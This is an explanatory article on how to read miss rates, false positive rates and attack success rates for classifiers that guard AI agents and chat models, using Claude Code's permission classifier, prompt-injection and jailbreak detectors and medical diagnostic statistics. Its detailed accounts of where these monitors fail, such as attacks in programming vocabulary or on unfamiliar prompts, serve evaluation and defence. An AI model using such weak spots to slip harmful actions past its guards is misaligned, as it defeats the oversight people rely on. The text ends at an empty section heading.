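# Comparing error rates and attack success rates measured in different settings for one AI system

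## What error rates and attack success rates count

The coding agent Claude Code has a permission classifier, a program that decides which of the agent's actions may run without a person's approval. Published miss rates for this one classifier include 17%, 5.7%, 81% and 7%. These figures don't contradict each other, because each is a fraction based on counts of different things.

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into classes, here "block" and "allow". Developers use classifiers as guards. For example, Constitutional Classifiers, made by the AI company Anthropic, screen what users ask a chat model and what the model answers. An agent is a model that also takes actions, such as running commands, editing files and sending data over a network. A classifier that guards an agent reviews these actions before they take effect. In the "auto mode" of Anthropic's agent Claude Code, a classifier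 takes over approvals that users would otherwise give by hand.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports the 17%, measured on 52 dangerous actions that the agent attempted in employees' real sessions, and the 5.7%, measured on 1,000 generated attempts to send data where it should not go. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) measured 81% on deliberately ambiguous requests, including file edits that the classifier never reviews. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the 7%, measured on synthetic attacks designed to find the classifier's weak points. Ji and colleagues warn against comparing their 81% directly with the 17%, and Anthropic warns against reading the 7% as the miss rate on real traffic.

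A figure's setting is the way evaluators obtained it, and most published figures come from one of three settings. A test set is a fixed collection of labelled cases on which evaluators score the system. In traffic sampling, evaluators draw cases from real use and check how the system handled them. Red-teaming is a deliberate search, by people or programs, for inputs that make the system fail. These settings can overlap. For example, Anthropic's 52 actions came from real use but became a test set once staff had picked and labelled them.

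In a pilot evaluation of AI applications, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) similarly distinguishes model testing, which uses a pre-defined set of prompts, from red teaming by human testers and from field testing, in which people use the application in realistic settings. The field testers follow written instructions, so their sessions are not quite real traffic. The pilot's example risk scores, which run to 10 with higher meaning riskier, vary widely between settings. A meal-planning application scored 6.30 in model testing, 3.39 in red teaming and 2.80 in field testing, while a travel-planning application scored 0.72, 2.88 and 2.36. These scores combine expert annotations and testers' impressions and are not error rates, but the meal-planning result counts against the assumption that red teaming always gives the worst figure.

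### The two-by-two table

The basic rates for a blocking classifier all come from four counts: harmful cases blocked, harmful cases allowed, harmless cases blocked, and harmless cases allowed. Medicine uses the same layout to evaluate diagnostic tests, and the letters below follow *From blue November to broader diagnosis*, an article on that subject. The numbers are for a hypothetical agent that takes 100,000 actions, 100 of them harmful, under a classifier that misses 10% of the harmful actions and blocks 1% of the harmless ones.

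| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | *a* = 90 (true positives) | *b* = 999 (false positives, or false alarms) | 1,089 |
| Allowed | *c* = 10 (false negatives, or misses) | *d* = 98,901 (true negatives) | 98,911 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Each rate divides one part of this table by another.

| Rate | Fraction | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate (in medicine, prevalence) | (*a* + *c*) / all | 100 of 100,000 = 0.1% |
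| False negative rate, or miss rate | *c* / (*a* + *c*) | 10 of 100 = 10% |
| Recall, or sensitivity | *a* / (*a* + *c*) | 90 of 100 = 90% |
| False positive rate | *b* / (*b* + *d*) | 999 of 99,900 = 1% |
| Share of all decisions that are wrong | (*b* + *c*) / all | 1,009 of 100,000 = about 1.0% |
| Share of allowed actions that are harmful | *c* / (*c* + *d*) | 10 of 98,911 = about 0.01% |
| Share of blocked actions that are harmful (positive predictive value, or precision) | *a* / (*a* + *b*) | 90 of 1,089 = about 8.3% |

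People use "the error rate" for the 10%, the 1.0% and the 0.01%. All three correctly describe the same 100,000 actions, though the largest is about a thousand times the smallest. Someone who wants to know what share of dangerous actions get past the guard needs the 10%, while someone who wants to know how likely it is that an action already let through did damage needs the 0.01%.

When harm is rare, the share of all decisions that are wrong is the least useful of these measures, because it depends mostly on the harmless cases. Suppose the developer replaced the classifier with one that allowed everything. It would miss all 100 harmful actions but raise no false alarms, so only 0.1% of its decisions would be wrong, a tenth of the original classifier's error rate.

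The dependence on the base rate is easy to write down. Let *p* be the base rate, *m* the miss rate and *f* the false positive rate. Then

share of decisions that are wrong = *pm* + (1 − *p*)*f*

share of allowed actions that are harmful = *pm* / [*pm* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)]

If harmful actions were ten times as common in the example, at 1,000 in 100,000, and *m* and *f* stayed the same, the share of wrong decisions would rise only from 1.01% to 1.09%. The share of allowed actions that are harmful would rise about tenfold, to 0.1%, and the share of blocked actions that are harmful would rise from 8.3% to nearly 48%. Prevalence affects the results of medical tests in the same way. *Disease Prevalence Matters*, an article on testing for the coronavirus, gives an antigen test with a sensitivity of 69.2% and a specificity (one minus the false positive rate) of 99.1%. The share of that test's positive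 results that are true is 7.1% when one person in a thousand has the infection and 43.7% when one in a hundred has it.

A test set's base rate usually results from how its makers built it. In the benchmark that Ji and colleagues ran, 142 of the 253 actions they scored were unsafe, a base rate of 56%. Any figure from such a set that combines harmful and harmless cases needs recalculating before anyone applies it to ordinary use.

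The miss rate and the false positive rate are each calculated within one column, so a change in the base rate does not by itself change them. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* treats sensitivity and specificity as stable properties of a test, but notes that study design and the population can shift them, a caveat that matters a good deal for AI classifiers. The 17%, 5.7%, 81% and 7% are all miss rates, so the base rate cannot explain the spread between them. The harmful cases, the version of the classifier, or what the evaluators counted as a miss must have differed.

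Some published rates combine misses with false alarms. In its pilot, NIST counts a guardrail as violated when an application releases prohibited content and also when it withholds permitted content. Readers can't separate the two kinds of error in such a violation rate without the underlying counts.

An attack success rate excludes harmless inputs. Its denominator is the number of attacks, and its numerator is the number of those that a judge (the person, rule or model that decides whether a failure occurred) counts as successful. But "attack" can mean either a single attempt or a goal, such as getting a model to answer one particular forbidden question. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that the published figure is a share of goals, and an attacker may have made one attempt at a goal or several hundred. The rate per goal is therefore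 different from the rate per attempt, and anyone reporting an attack success rate has to state which one they mean.

An attack success rate also differs from the classifier's miss rate. To succeed against a guarded agent, an attack must get the agent to attempt a harmful action and then get that action past the classifier. If 5% of attacks achieve the first step and the classifier misses 10% of the resulting actions, the attack success rate per attempt is 0.5%. Anthropic commissioned a test of indirect prompt injection, in which attackers hide instructions in material that an agent reads. With permission checks switched off, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded 0.09% of the time on average. No attack succeeded with auto mode switched on, but this is weak evidence about the classifier's miss rate because the classifier had very few harmful actions to catch.

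### Target quantities

A measured figure describes the cases that somebody counted, but readers usually want to know about other cases, such as how often the classifier will miss a harmful action in customers' sessions next month. The exact real-world quantity that a figure should estimate is its target quantity, which statisticians call the estimand.

Chouldechova and colleagues explain the distinction with a clinical trial. If 65% of patients on a new treatment survive and 40% of patients on the old one do, the first number is larger, but the claim that the new treatment is better needs more support because it extends to a wider population. If the 65% referred to survival after two years and the 40% to survival after three, the comparison would fail however many patients took part. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that comparisons of attack success rates often fail in this way, and that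 comparing two rates requires comparable target quantities and a valid measurement of each.

Two figures for one system can differ because they estimate different quantities, because one of them is biased, or because the samples are small and the results vary by chance. A figure is biased if the method used to measure it tends to give results that are too high, or too low, however often evaluators repeat it. Collecting more cases of the same kind reduces only the variation due to chance, so it makes a biased figure more precise without correcting the bias.

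The same results can be used to estimate more than one quantity. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of its 2026 guidance on statistical models for AI evaluation, distinguishes a model's accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The two estimates may be close, but the second is more uncertain because the benchmark's questions are themselves a sample. NIST notes that two models can differ significantly on the benchmark's questions but not on the wider population. Similarly, the 5.7% can describe either the 1,000 generated attempts or attempts like them in general. Only the second reading needs an allowance for the choice of attempts.

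Whether a figure is biased also depends on what it is meant to estimate. The 52 actions behind the 17% came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it later, so the set excludes harmful actions that nobody noticed. If the classifier tends to miss the same actions that people miss, 17% is too low as an estimate for all the harmful actions the agent attempts, but this does not bias it as an estimate for the harmful actions that people notice.

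### Confidence intervals and the rule of three

A confidence interval is the range of true values reasonably compatible with a measured figure, given the chance variation expected at that sample size. If evaluators drew many samples and calculated a 95% interval from each, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true value. The 95% describes this procedure, not the chance that the true value lies in the one interval they published. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a review of 55 studies, lists that misreading among the common errors and reports such misunderstandings even among people with advanced statistical training.

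For a rate *r* measured on *n* independent cases, a rough 95% interval is

*r* ± 1.96 × √[*r*(1 − *r*)/*n*]

Because of the square root, halving the interval's width takes four times as many cases. For a miss rate of 17% on 52 cases, the formula gives about 7% to 27%, and Wilson's formula, which is more accurate for small samples, gives about 9% to 29%. The true rate could therefore be one in ten or one in four. Both ranges are still far below the interval of 73.8% to 87.4% that Ji and colleagues give for their 81%, so chance does not explain the difference between the 17% and the 81%.

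The rough formula doesn't work when evaluators see no failures, because it gives an interval of zero width. In that case they can use the rule of three, which says that if *n* independent trials produce no failures, the true failure rate is at most about 3/*n* at 95% confidence. If the true rate is *r*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. The largest *r* for which this chance is still 5% is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A classifier that catches all of 300 harmful test actions may therefore still have a true miss rate of up to about 1%.

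Drug safety researchers use the rule because a trial can easily be too small to show a rare side effect. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* adds that the rule also applies to subgroups. If only 50 of the 300 test actions were deletions, the ceiling for deletions is 6%, not 1%. The same article notes that the rule can give a higher frequency for an unobserved side effect than the true one. This is because 3/*n* is a ceiling, which is high for a small trial whatever the true frequency is.

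Independence is the condition that AI evaluations most easily break. In the prompt injection test that Anthropic commissioned, none of the 720 attempts succeeded against the Claude models running auto mode. If the attempts were independent, the upper bound on the success rate would be about 0.4% per attempt. But they consisted of 72 scenarios, each run ten times. If runs of the same scenario nearly always have the same result, the repeats add almost no information, and the upper bound is closer to 3/72, or about 4%. The right value lies somewhere between, and finding it would require measuring how much results vary between runs of a scenario.

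The rule also assumes that the evaluators would have recognised a failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to pooling evidence on the harms of treatments, places the question of how thorough the methods for detecting harm were ahead of the question about numbers. If a judge overlooks half of all successful attacks, a count of zero in 300 attempts puts a ceiling of 1% on the rate of successes the judge can recognise and about 2% on the rate of all successes.

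## Test sets and the choice of cases

Evaluators score a classifier on a test set by collecting harmful and harmless cases, labeling them, setting a blocking threshold, and counting the errors. Their choices at each step can change the miss rate far more than chance does.

### Collecting and labelling cases

Harmful cases come from real incidents, from collections of earlier attacks, or from a language model that generates them. Incidents are the most realistic source, but there are few of them, which is why Anthropic's staff had only 52 dangerous actions to work with. Cursor, a company that makes a coding agent, faced the same shortage when it built Auto-review, a classifier that decides which of the agent's actions may run. It started with about 12 hours of its own developers' sessions, removed duplicates of common actions and was left with 6,122 labelled rows (Gomes and McPeak, *Governing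 agent autonomy with Auto-review*). The worst actions seldom occur in normal use, so Cursor also generated cases in which the agent might read secrets, touch production data or follow untrusted instructions.

In a set like this, the false positive rate mostly measures performance on the everyday work of Cursor's developers, while the miss rate mostly measures performance on dangers that somebody at Cursor thought of. Removing duplicates can also change the false positive rate. Suppose developers take 1,000 harmless actions, of which 500 are the same command and 500 are all different, and the classifier blocks 20 of the different ones. The false positive rate is 2% with the duplicates and about 4% without them.

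Academic test sets rely more on published collections. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) tests detectors of prompt injection. Its attacks come from three public data sets, plus variants that a language model, GPT-4o-mini, wrote for two kinds of attack that had few public examples. Most of its harmless prompts come from four public collections of instructions and conversations, and GPT-4o-mini rewrote all of them. The main collection has 35,000 prompts, 3,918 of which form the test set.

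Shire and Kim kept the labels from the original collections and gave each rewritten prompt the label of its source. They checked labels more closely in a separate set of 1,472 harmless prompts that resemble attacks, most of them about security. A second person labelled 200 of these without seeing the first person's labels, and the two agreed on whether the prompt was harmless in 199 cases. Labels can also go out of date. When Cursor changed the categories of behaviour its classifier should recognise, it had to relabel its cases or rebuild the set.

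### Case mix and the spectrum effect

The miss rate on a test set is an average over the harmful cases in it. If the set contains several kinds of case, and kind *i* makes up a share *wᵢ* of the harmful cases and has a miss rate *mᵢ*, then

overall miss rate = *w*₁*m*₁ + *w*₂*m*₂ + …

Suppose a classifier misses 5% of plainly dangerous actions and 60% of ambiguous ones, such as deleting files that the user may or may not have wanted deleted. The same classifier's overall miss rate is 10.5% if ambiguous actions make up 10% of the harmful cases (0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 60%), and 49% if they make up 80%. The mix of cases can also change which of two classifiers has the lower overall miss rate.

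| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rate on plain cases | 5% | 10% |
| Miss rate on ambiguous cases | 60% | 40% |
| Overall, with 10% ambiguous cases | 10.5% | 13% |
| Overall, with 80% ambiguous cases | 49% | 34% |

Medical researchers call this the spectrum effect. In *Problems of Spectrum and Bias in Evaluating the Efficacy of Diagnostic Tests* (1978), Ransohoff and Feinstein argued that a study makes a test look better than it is if the study includes too narrow a range of patients with and without the disease. Their examples were the carcinoembryonic antigen and nitro-blue tetrazolium tests, which doctors were optimistic about at first but later found disappointing.

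*The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) explains why a test's error rate depends on who is tested. Many diseases lie on a continuum, and every measurement has some error. A small error often changes the result for someone close to the diagnostic cut-off but rarely for someone far from it, so a sample with many borderline patients produces more mistakes. In the paper's hypothetical example, a test for bacterial infection has a sensitivity and a specificity of 97% when researchers compare patients from an ear, nose and throat clinic with patients from an orthopaedic clinic. In the general population, where many more people are borderline, sensitivity falls to 72% and specificity to 92%, so the test misses 28% of infections instead of 3%.

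A change in the base rate doesn't affect the miss rate if the harmful cases change only in number. But a clinic with more sick patients often has sicker patients too, and a sample with more attacks may contain different kinds of attacks. Usher-Smith and colleagues cite a review of 23 meta-analyses in which sensitivity or specificity varied with prevalence in about one in three.

The false positive rate depends on the mix of harmless cases in the same way. *Sensitivity is not an intrinsic property of a diagnostic test*, an article on detecting a stomach infection, notes that specificity varies with the other illnesses that uninfected patients have. Similarly, a prompt injection detector may mistake an innocent question about prompt injection for an attack. Shire and Kim's best detector blocked 1.2% of the harmless prompts in the ordinary test set, but 31% of the harmless security-related prompts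 they had selected from public collections and 48% of those they had written to resemble attacks.

Their results on attacks vary as widely. Another detector, which they trained from a small language model called DistilBERT, missed under 1% of attacks phrased in medical, legal or financial vocabulary and 56.5% of attacks phrased in programming vocabulary. With equal numbers of attacks from each field, it missed about 14% overall, which is far from its miss rate in any of them. The programming rate varied a good deal between five training runs, but it is still much more useful than the average to someone choosing a guard for a coding agent. An evaluator who knows how common each kind of case is in real use can also reweight the separate rates to match.

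### The blocking threshold and the score

Most classifiers give each case a numerical score, and the developer chooses the threshold above which the system blocks a case. Lowering the threshold reduces misses and increases false positives, so a miss rate is hard to interpret without the false positive rate at the same threshold.

Evaluators often set a threshold by first choosing a limit on false positives. For a 5% limit, they score a sample of harmless cases and set the threshold at the value that 95% of them fall below. The limit then holds for harmless cases like those in the sample but may not hold for others. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, tested this on detectors of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model produce what it would otherwise refuse. They set thresholds for a 5% false positive rate on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection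 of instructions, and then ran the detectors on harmless prompts from real users. One detector, MTK, blocked 11.6% to 27.2% of these prompts, depending on which of four language models it protected.

Chance cannot explain this. Ten of the 200 prompts lie above a 5% threshold, so the true rate on similar prompts could plausibly be from about 2% to 8%, but not 27%. The extra blocking also raises the detection figures. With the Dolly threshold, MTK caught 96.5% of attacks on one of the four models while blocking 23.6% of real users' harmless prompts. When Tehabsim and colleagues reset the thresholds on real users' prompts, they controlled false positives better but found large gaps in the kinds of attack the detectors caught.

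Researchers often publish a summary score in place of the two error rates. One is F1, which combines precision and recall. In the letters of the two-by-two table,

F1 = 2*a* / (2*a* + *b* + *c*)

F1 also depends on the base rate, because it is calculated partly from precision. Shire and Kim's best detector has an F1 of 0.988 on a test set in which 53% of prompts are attacks. Given its false positive rate of 1.2%, that implies a miss rate of about 1.2%. If only 1% of prompts were attacks and both error rates stayed the same, its F1 would be about 0.61.

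The other common summary is the area under the curve (AUC), also written AUROC. It is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. AUC doesn't depend on the base rate or on any threshold, which makes it useful for comparing how well detectors rank cases. But a detector with a high AUC can still catch no attacks at the threshold a developer would use. For example, if a detector scores 5% of harmless cases above every attack and the other 95% below every attack, its AUC is 0.95, but it catches nothing at any threshold that keeps the false positive rate below 5%. Tehabsim and colleagues found milder real examples, in which a detector had a high AUC for a family of attacks but caught few of them at a low false positive rate.

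### Tuning, leakage and unfamiliar data

A developer who uses the same cases to improve a classifier and to score it will get a score that is too good. Suppose a developer tries 20 versions of a classifier's instructions on 200 harmful cases, and every version has a true miss rate of 10%. If the versions' errors are independent, their measured rates will scatter around 10% with a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points, and the lowest of the 20 will typically be about 6%. If the developer publishes that lowest rate, the apparent improvement is due to chance. The usual remedy is to tune on one set, called a validation or development set, and to score once on another.

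Shire and Kim followed this practice for the three detectors they trained, choosing each one's threshold on 3,989 validation prompts before scoring it on the test set. They ran the four detectors made by others at their default settings. Cursor used its test cases to find unstable decisions and tighten the classifier, and Gomes and McPeak mention no separate set for a final check. That is a reasonable way to develop a product, but a miss rate measured on those cases would probably be lower than the miss rate on new ones.

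Leakage, where test cases or close copies of them are in the data a classifier learned from, has a similar effect. If a collection includes paraphrases, a random split will put some versions of a prompt in the training data and others in the test set, so Shire and Kim kept all paraphrases of a prompt on the same side of the split. Generated cases can raise a score even without copying, because text from one model and one set of instructions tends to be uniform. Shire and Kim's best detector had an F1 of 0.997 on the test prompts that came from GPT-4o-mini's attack variants and similar templates, and 0.983 on the rest. The gap is small, but adding more generated cases would raise the overall score without any change in the detector.

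A stricter check keeps whole data sets out of training. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, collected 18 data sets with about 105,000 prompts and trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of language models. He tested them on new prompts from the same data sets, then retrained them with each data set left out in turn and tested them on the one left out. With activations from Llama-3.1-8B, AUC was 0.996 on data sets used in training and 0.912 on those left out, which means the chance that a harmless prompt outscores a harmful one rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. With activations from three other language models, AUC fell by between 8 and 16.5 percentage points.

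The average hides large differences between data sets. For six data sets with official test splits, Fomin could compare accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar data directly, although the two figures come from different samples of prompts. Accuracy fell from 94.5% to 69.1% on one data set but only from 97.9% to 96.7% on another. The classifiers may have relied partly on signs of where a prompt came from, since a separate classifier could identify the source data set with up to 96.6% accuracy. Such signs reveal the correct label when a data set contains only attacks or only harmless prompts. But such data sets don't explain the gap, which averaged 12.5 percentage points on five data sets that contain both. Fomin also doesn't conclude that shortcuts in general caused the gap, because removing the 14 shortcuts he had identified barely changed the AUC.

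*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) found a much larger drop by comparing public prompts with 145 newly written ones. Qwen3Guard-8B, the best overall of ten guard models, classified 91.0% of the public prompts correctly and 33.8% of the new ones. The public set includes about 500 harmless prompts and nearly all the new ones are harmful, but this difference in base rates explains little of the drop. Young's totals imply that the model caught about 90% of the harmful public prompts and about a third of the harmful new ones.

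It is much harder to tell whether Qwen3Guard had seen the public prompts in training or whether the new ones were more difficult. Young framed many of the new prompts as ordinary business or research requests, while many of the public ones ask openly for something harmful. The spectrum effect alone could produce a large drop. Young acknowledges that the results don't prove leakage. Separating the two explanations would require new prompts that ask for harmful things as openly as the public ones do.

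A test set that is unfamiliar to one detector may be familiar to another. Meta's *LlamaFirewall* (2025) describes a jailbreak test set that the company built from data its own detector, PromptGuard, had not been trained on. Meta published no competitors' scores on this set because other detectors might have trained on the same prompts. *Confidently Wrong* (2026), a study of prompt injection detectors, describes an evaluation that removes duplicates across data sets, leaves each data set out of training in turn, and applies a single threshold with a low false positive rate to all of them. The single threshold matters because nobody can retune a deployed detector for each new source of prompts.

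Unfamiliar data can also change the ranking of detectors. In *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, Akinrele and Gowda (2026) compared several kinds of detector on familiar data and on outside test sets. Detectors based on neural language models did best overall, but a simpler word-based detector remained competitive on a set where harmless prompts and attacks are hard to tell apart. No detector ranked first in every test, so a developer can't safely choose one by its score on a single set.

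### Paired permissions

Test sets for agents raise a further difficulty, because the same action can be safe or dangerous depending on who allowed it. If every refund in a test set is fraudulent and every file search is innocent, a classifier can score perfectly by blocking refunds and nothing else. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) removes this shortcut with 50 scenarios, each of which places one fixed operation in four contexts that differ only in the evidence of permission. The operation is lawful in two of the contexts and forbidden in the others. For example, a refund might be lawful while an employee's authority to issue it is active, and forbidden after someone revokes that authority. A classifier that always blocks, or always allows, gets half the cases wrong.

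Three security experts labelled the 200 contexts independently, and all three agreed on 186. Jing and colleagues then tested eight guards on 40 of the scenarios, which gave 80 lawful and 80 forbidden requests. A smaller version of Qwen3Guard, which checks for harmful content but not for permission, allowed all the lawful requests and 72 of the forbidden ones. Two guards, Qwen3.5-27B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, made no errors. By the rule of three, a guard that catches all 80 forbidden requests could still have a miss rate of nearly 4%, or more if requests from the same scenario tend to succeed or fail together.

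Those two performed differently on a second set of cases, which consists of 1,215 requests from public examples of formal access rules, labeled by the software that enforces the rules. Qwen3.5-27B approved one of the 448 forbidden requests and wrongly denied ten of the 767 lawful ones. Safeguard approved 12 forbidden requests and wrongly denied 174 lawful ones, a false positive rate of 23%, compared with 0% on the first set.

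The study also shows why evaluators need to check how a system blocked a case. In one arrangement, Jing and colleagues asked the smaller model Qwen3.5-9B to list the policy requirements and evidence along with its decision. On 117 to 124 of the 160 requests, it gave no decision that the software could read, so the system blocked them by default. In each run, the system let through only one or two of the 80 forbidden requests, an apparently excellent miss rate of 1% to 3%, but it also let through only 10 to 13 of the 80 lawful ones.

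### Comparing two versions

The main advantage of a test set is that evaluators can run the same cases on each version of a classifier. Real traffic changes from week to week, so a difference between two versions may reflect a change in what users were doing. Shire and Kim published digital fingerprints of their files so that anyone can confirm that two scores come from the same prompts. Even with the same prompts, scores from before and after a change of labels are not comparable, as Cursor's relabelling shows.

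Evaluators can also compare results case by case. Jing and colleagues compared a version of Qwen3.5-9B that gave only a decision with one that gave its findings in an enforced format. In one run, the second version completed 13 lawful requests that the first had blocked, but blocked two that the first had completed: a delegated refund and a clinical handoff. Comparing only the totals would show a net gain of 11 without revealing the two losses.

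Young used McNemar's test for comparisons like this. It ignores the cases on which two versions agree and asks whether the disagreements are lopsided. With *g* gains and *l* losses, the statistic is

(*g* − *l*)² / (*g* + *l*)

For 13 gains and two losses, this statistic is about 8.1. If the cases were independent, a value above 3.84 would occur by chance less than 5% of the time. They aren't quite independent, because each scenario supplies two lawful requests. Jing and colleagues repeated the comparison six times across two models and found a significant change in only one comparison. Their tests kept requests from the same scenario together and corrected for the number of comparisons.

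A model can give different answers when the same cases are repeated, because many models choose their output partly at random. In three runs on the same 80 forbidden requests, the decision-only version of Qwen3.5-9B allowed 3, 0 and 14, so a single run could have given a miss rate of 0% or 17.5%. Cursor ran its cases repeatedly for this reason. It treated a case that the classifier allowed six times and blocked four times as a sign that the instructions were unclear.

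## Sampling real traffic

A developer who wants to know how often a classifier fails in ordinary use has to sample real traffic and check the cases. This works well for measuring false alarms but poorly for measuring misses, because harmful cases are rare and the missed ones lie among a huge number of cases that nobody has checked.

### From traffic to a rate

The developer first decides which traffic is eligible for sampling. This could be traffic from all users, only from users who agreed to let the company read their conversations, or only from the company's own staff. The developer also chooses the time period and what counts as one case, such as a message, a conversation or an agent's action. The resulting rate applies only to eligible traffic from that period.

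The classifier then runs on the eligible traffic, either live or in a shadow deployment, where it records its decisions without acting on them. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) used a shadow deployment to test a new version of Anthropic's classifiers on a month of real traffic. One advantage of a shadow deployment is that users don't react to the classifier. When a live classifier wrongly refuses a question, the user may rephrase it three times and get three more refusals, so one misunderstanding adds four errors to the count. But attackers don't react either, so a shadow deployment can't show how many of them would find a way around the classifier once it started blocking.

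Next, the developer chooses which exchanges to review. In flagged-only sampling, reviewers read exchanges that the classifier, a user or an employee has marked as suspicious. Reviewers find harmful exchanges quickly this way, because many of the flagged ones are harmful, but they miss every failure that wasn't flagged. In random sampling, every eligible exchange has the same chance of selection, so the sample represents all the traffic, but nearly everything in it is harmless.

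A person or a model then judges each sampled exchange. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at the image-sharing platform Pinterest in which a language model labels a new sample every day, and policy experts label some of the same items as a check. The paper reports that this takes about a fifteenth of the time and less than a tenth of the cost of purely human review, with decisions of similar quality. When harm is rare, even a small rate of wrong labels can distort the result.

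Finally, the developer extrapolates from each sample to the group it came from. If reviewers read one in every 500 unflagged exchanges and find three harmful ones, the estimate is 1,500 harmful exchanges in all unflagged traffic.

### False alarms and misses in a million exchanges

Suppose a chat service handles 1,000,000 exchanges in a month and its classifier flags 1,000 of them. Reviewers read all 1,000 and find 600 harmful and 400 harmless. They also read 2,000 randomly chosen unflagged exchanges and find no harmful ones.

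By the rule of three, up to 3/2,000 (0.15%) of the unflagged exchanges could be harmful. The classifier may therefore have missed up to about 1,500 harmful exchanges among the 999,000 it did not flag.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Unflagged | 0 to about 1,500 | about 997,500 to 999,000 | 999,000 |

The false positive rate is 400 divided by the number of harmless exchanges. That number is between 997,900 and 999,400, so the rate is 0.04% across the whole range. Sampling error is small because 400 false alarms give a 95% interval of roughly 0.036% to 0.044%.

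If none of the 1,500 doubtful exchanges are misses, the miss rate is 0%, and if all of them are, it is 1,500/2,100, or about 71%. They hardly affect the false positive rate because they are few compared with the harmless traffic, but they could outnumber the harmful exchanges the classifier caught.

Reviewing more exchanges lowers the upper limit on the miss rate only slowly. To bring it down to 10%, the developer would have to show that the classifier missed no more than about 67 exchanges. That would take about 45,000 reviews with no harmful exchange among them, or 1,500 hours at two minutes each. Even a classifier with a true miss rate of 5% would fail this test about three times in four, because the sample would contain at least one of its misses.

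### Refusal rates

Many developers publish the share of all traffic that their classifier refuses, which requires no review at all. With *p* for the base rate, *m* for the miss rate and *f* for the false positive rate,

refusal rate = *p*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *p*)*f*

In the example, the refusal rate is 0.1%, two and a half times the false positive rate. The two rates are nearly equal only if almost all the refused traffic is harmless. The refusal rate rises when attacks become more common. If the number of harmful exchanges doubled and the classifier caught the same share of them, it would refuse about 0.16% of traffic, even though the false positive rate had not changed.

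When harm is rare, though, the refusal rate sets an approximate upper limit on the false positive rate. False alarms can't outnumber refusals, so a classifier that refuses 0.05% of traffic can't have a false positive rate much above 0.05%. Cunningham and colleagues report a refusal rate of this kind, at 0.05%. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports 0.38% for an earlier version, but that figure is an increase in refusals. A low refusal rate isn't evidence of a low miss rate, because a classifier that misses every harmful request can also have a low refusal rate.

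### Partial verification bias

Doctors have the same difficulty when the only way to confirm a disease is an invasive procedure. They mostly perform it on patients who have tested positive, so they seldom learn whether patients who tested negative have the disease. Researchers who calculate a test's accuracy only from patients who had the procedure then overestimate how well the test detects the disease. This is partial verification bias, which *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* also lists as referral bias and work-up bias.

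*Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives a hypothetical example of 500 patients scanned for cancer. The scan is abnormal in 100 patients, and 75 of them have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. The scan is normal in the other 400, and only 40 of them have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 5. Among the patients with a biopsy, the scan missed 5 of 55 cancers, or 9%. But 5 cancers in 40 biopsied patients with normal scans suggests about 50 cancers among all 400. The same calculation suggests about 67 cancers among the 100 patients with abnormal scans, so the scan's miss rate is about 50 of 117, or 43%.

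Begg and Greenes published this correction in 1983. For a classifier, let *N*₁ and *N*₀ be the numbers of flagged and unflagged exchanges, and let *h*₁ and *h*₀ be the shares of the reviewed exchanges in each group that turn out to be harmful. Then

miss rate = *N*₀*h*₀ / (*N*₁*h*₁ + *N*₀*h*₀)

The bias also affects the false positive rate, but in the other direction. Of the million exchanges, reviewers saw 2,400 harmless ones, 400 of which the classifier had flagged. Someone who forgot to extrapolate would report a false positive rate of 17% instead of 0.04%.

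The correction assumes that the chance of a review depends only on the classifier's decision, or on other facts that the developer has recorded and adjusted for. Statisticians call this "missing at random". Random sampling within the flagged and unflagged groups guarantees it, but the assumption fails if the developer chooses which unflagged exchanges to review based on user complaints. If half of those complaints were justified, the formula would imply that half of all unflagged traffic was harmful.

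In real data, the assumption can make a large difference to the estimated miss rate. *Correcting for partial verification bias in diagnostic accuracy studies* (Arifin and Yusof, 2025) analyses a heart scan given to 2,688 patients, only 471 of whom also had the invasive examination that confirms coronary artery disease. The scan's miss rate is 2.5% among those 471 patients and 18% after the Begg and Greenes correction. Another method, which allows for the possibility that doctors chose patients partly because of signs of disease that the data don't record, gives 29%.

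The correction also can't make up for finding too few misses. In Cronin and Vickers's example, the corrected miss rate is 43% if the biopsies find five cancers among the 40 patients with normal scans, 23% if they find two, 13% if they find one, and 0% if they find none. The estimate varies even more in the example of the million exchanges, where finding no harmful exchanges among the 2,000 unflagged ones gives 0% and finding one gives 45%.

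Medical researchers have published estimates of this kind. Cronin and Vickers cite a study of a human papillomavirus test that found no false negatives among the patients it verified, and so reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%. A single false negative would have reduced that figure to 70%. A much larger study of heart scans found 32 false negatives and estimated sensitivity at 65%. Finding 25 or 40 would have changed that estimate only to 68% or 62%.

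### Stratified sampling by score

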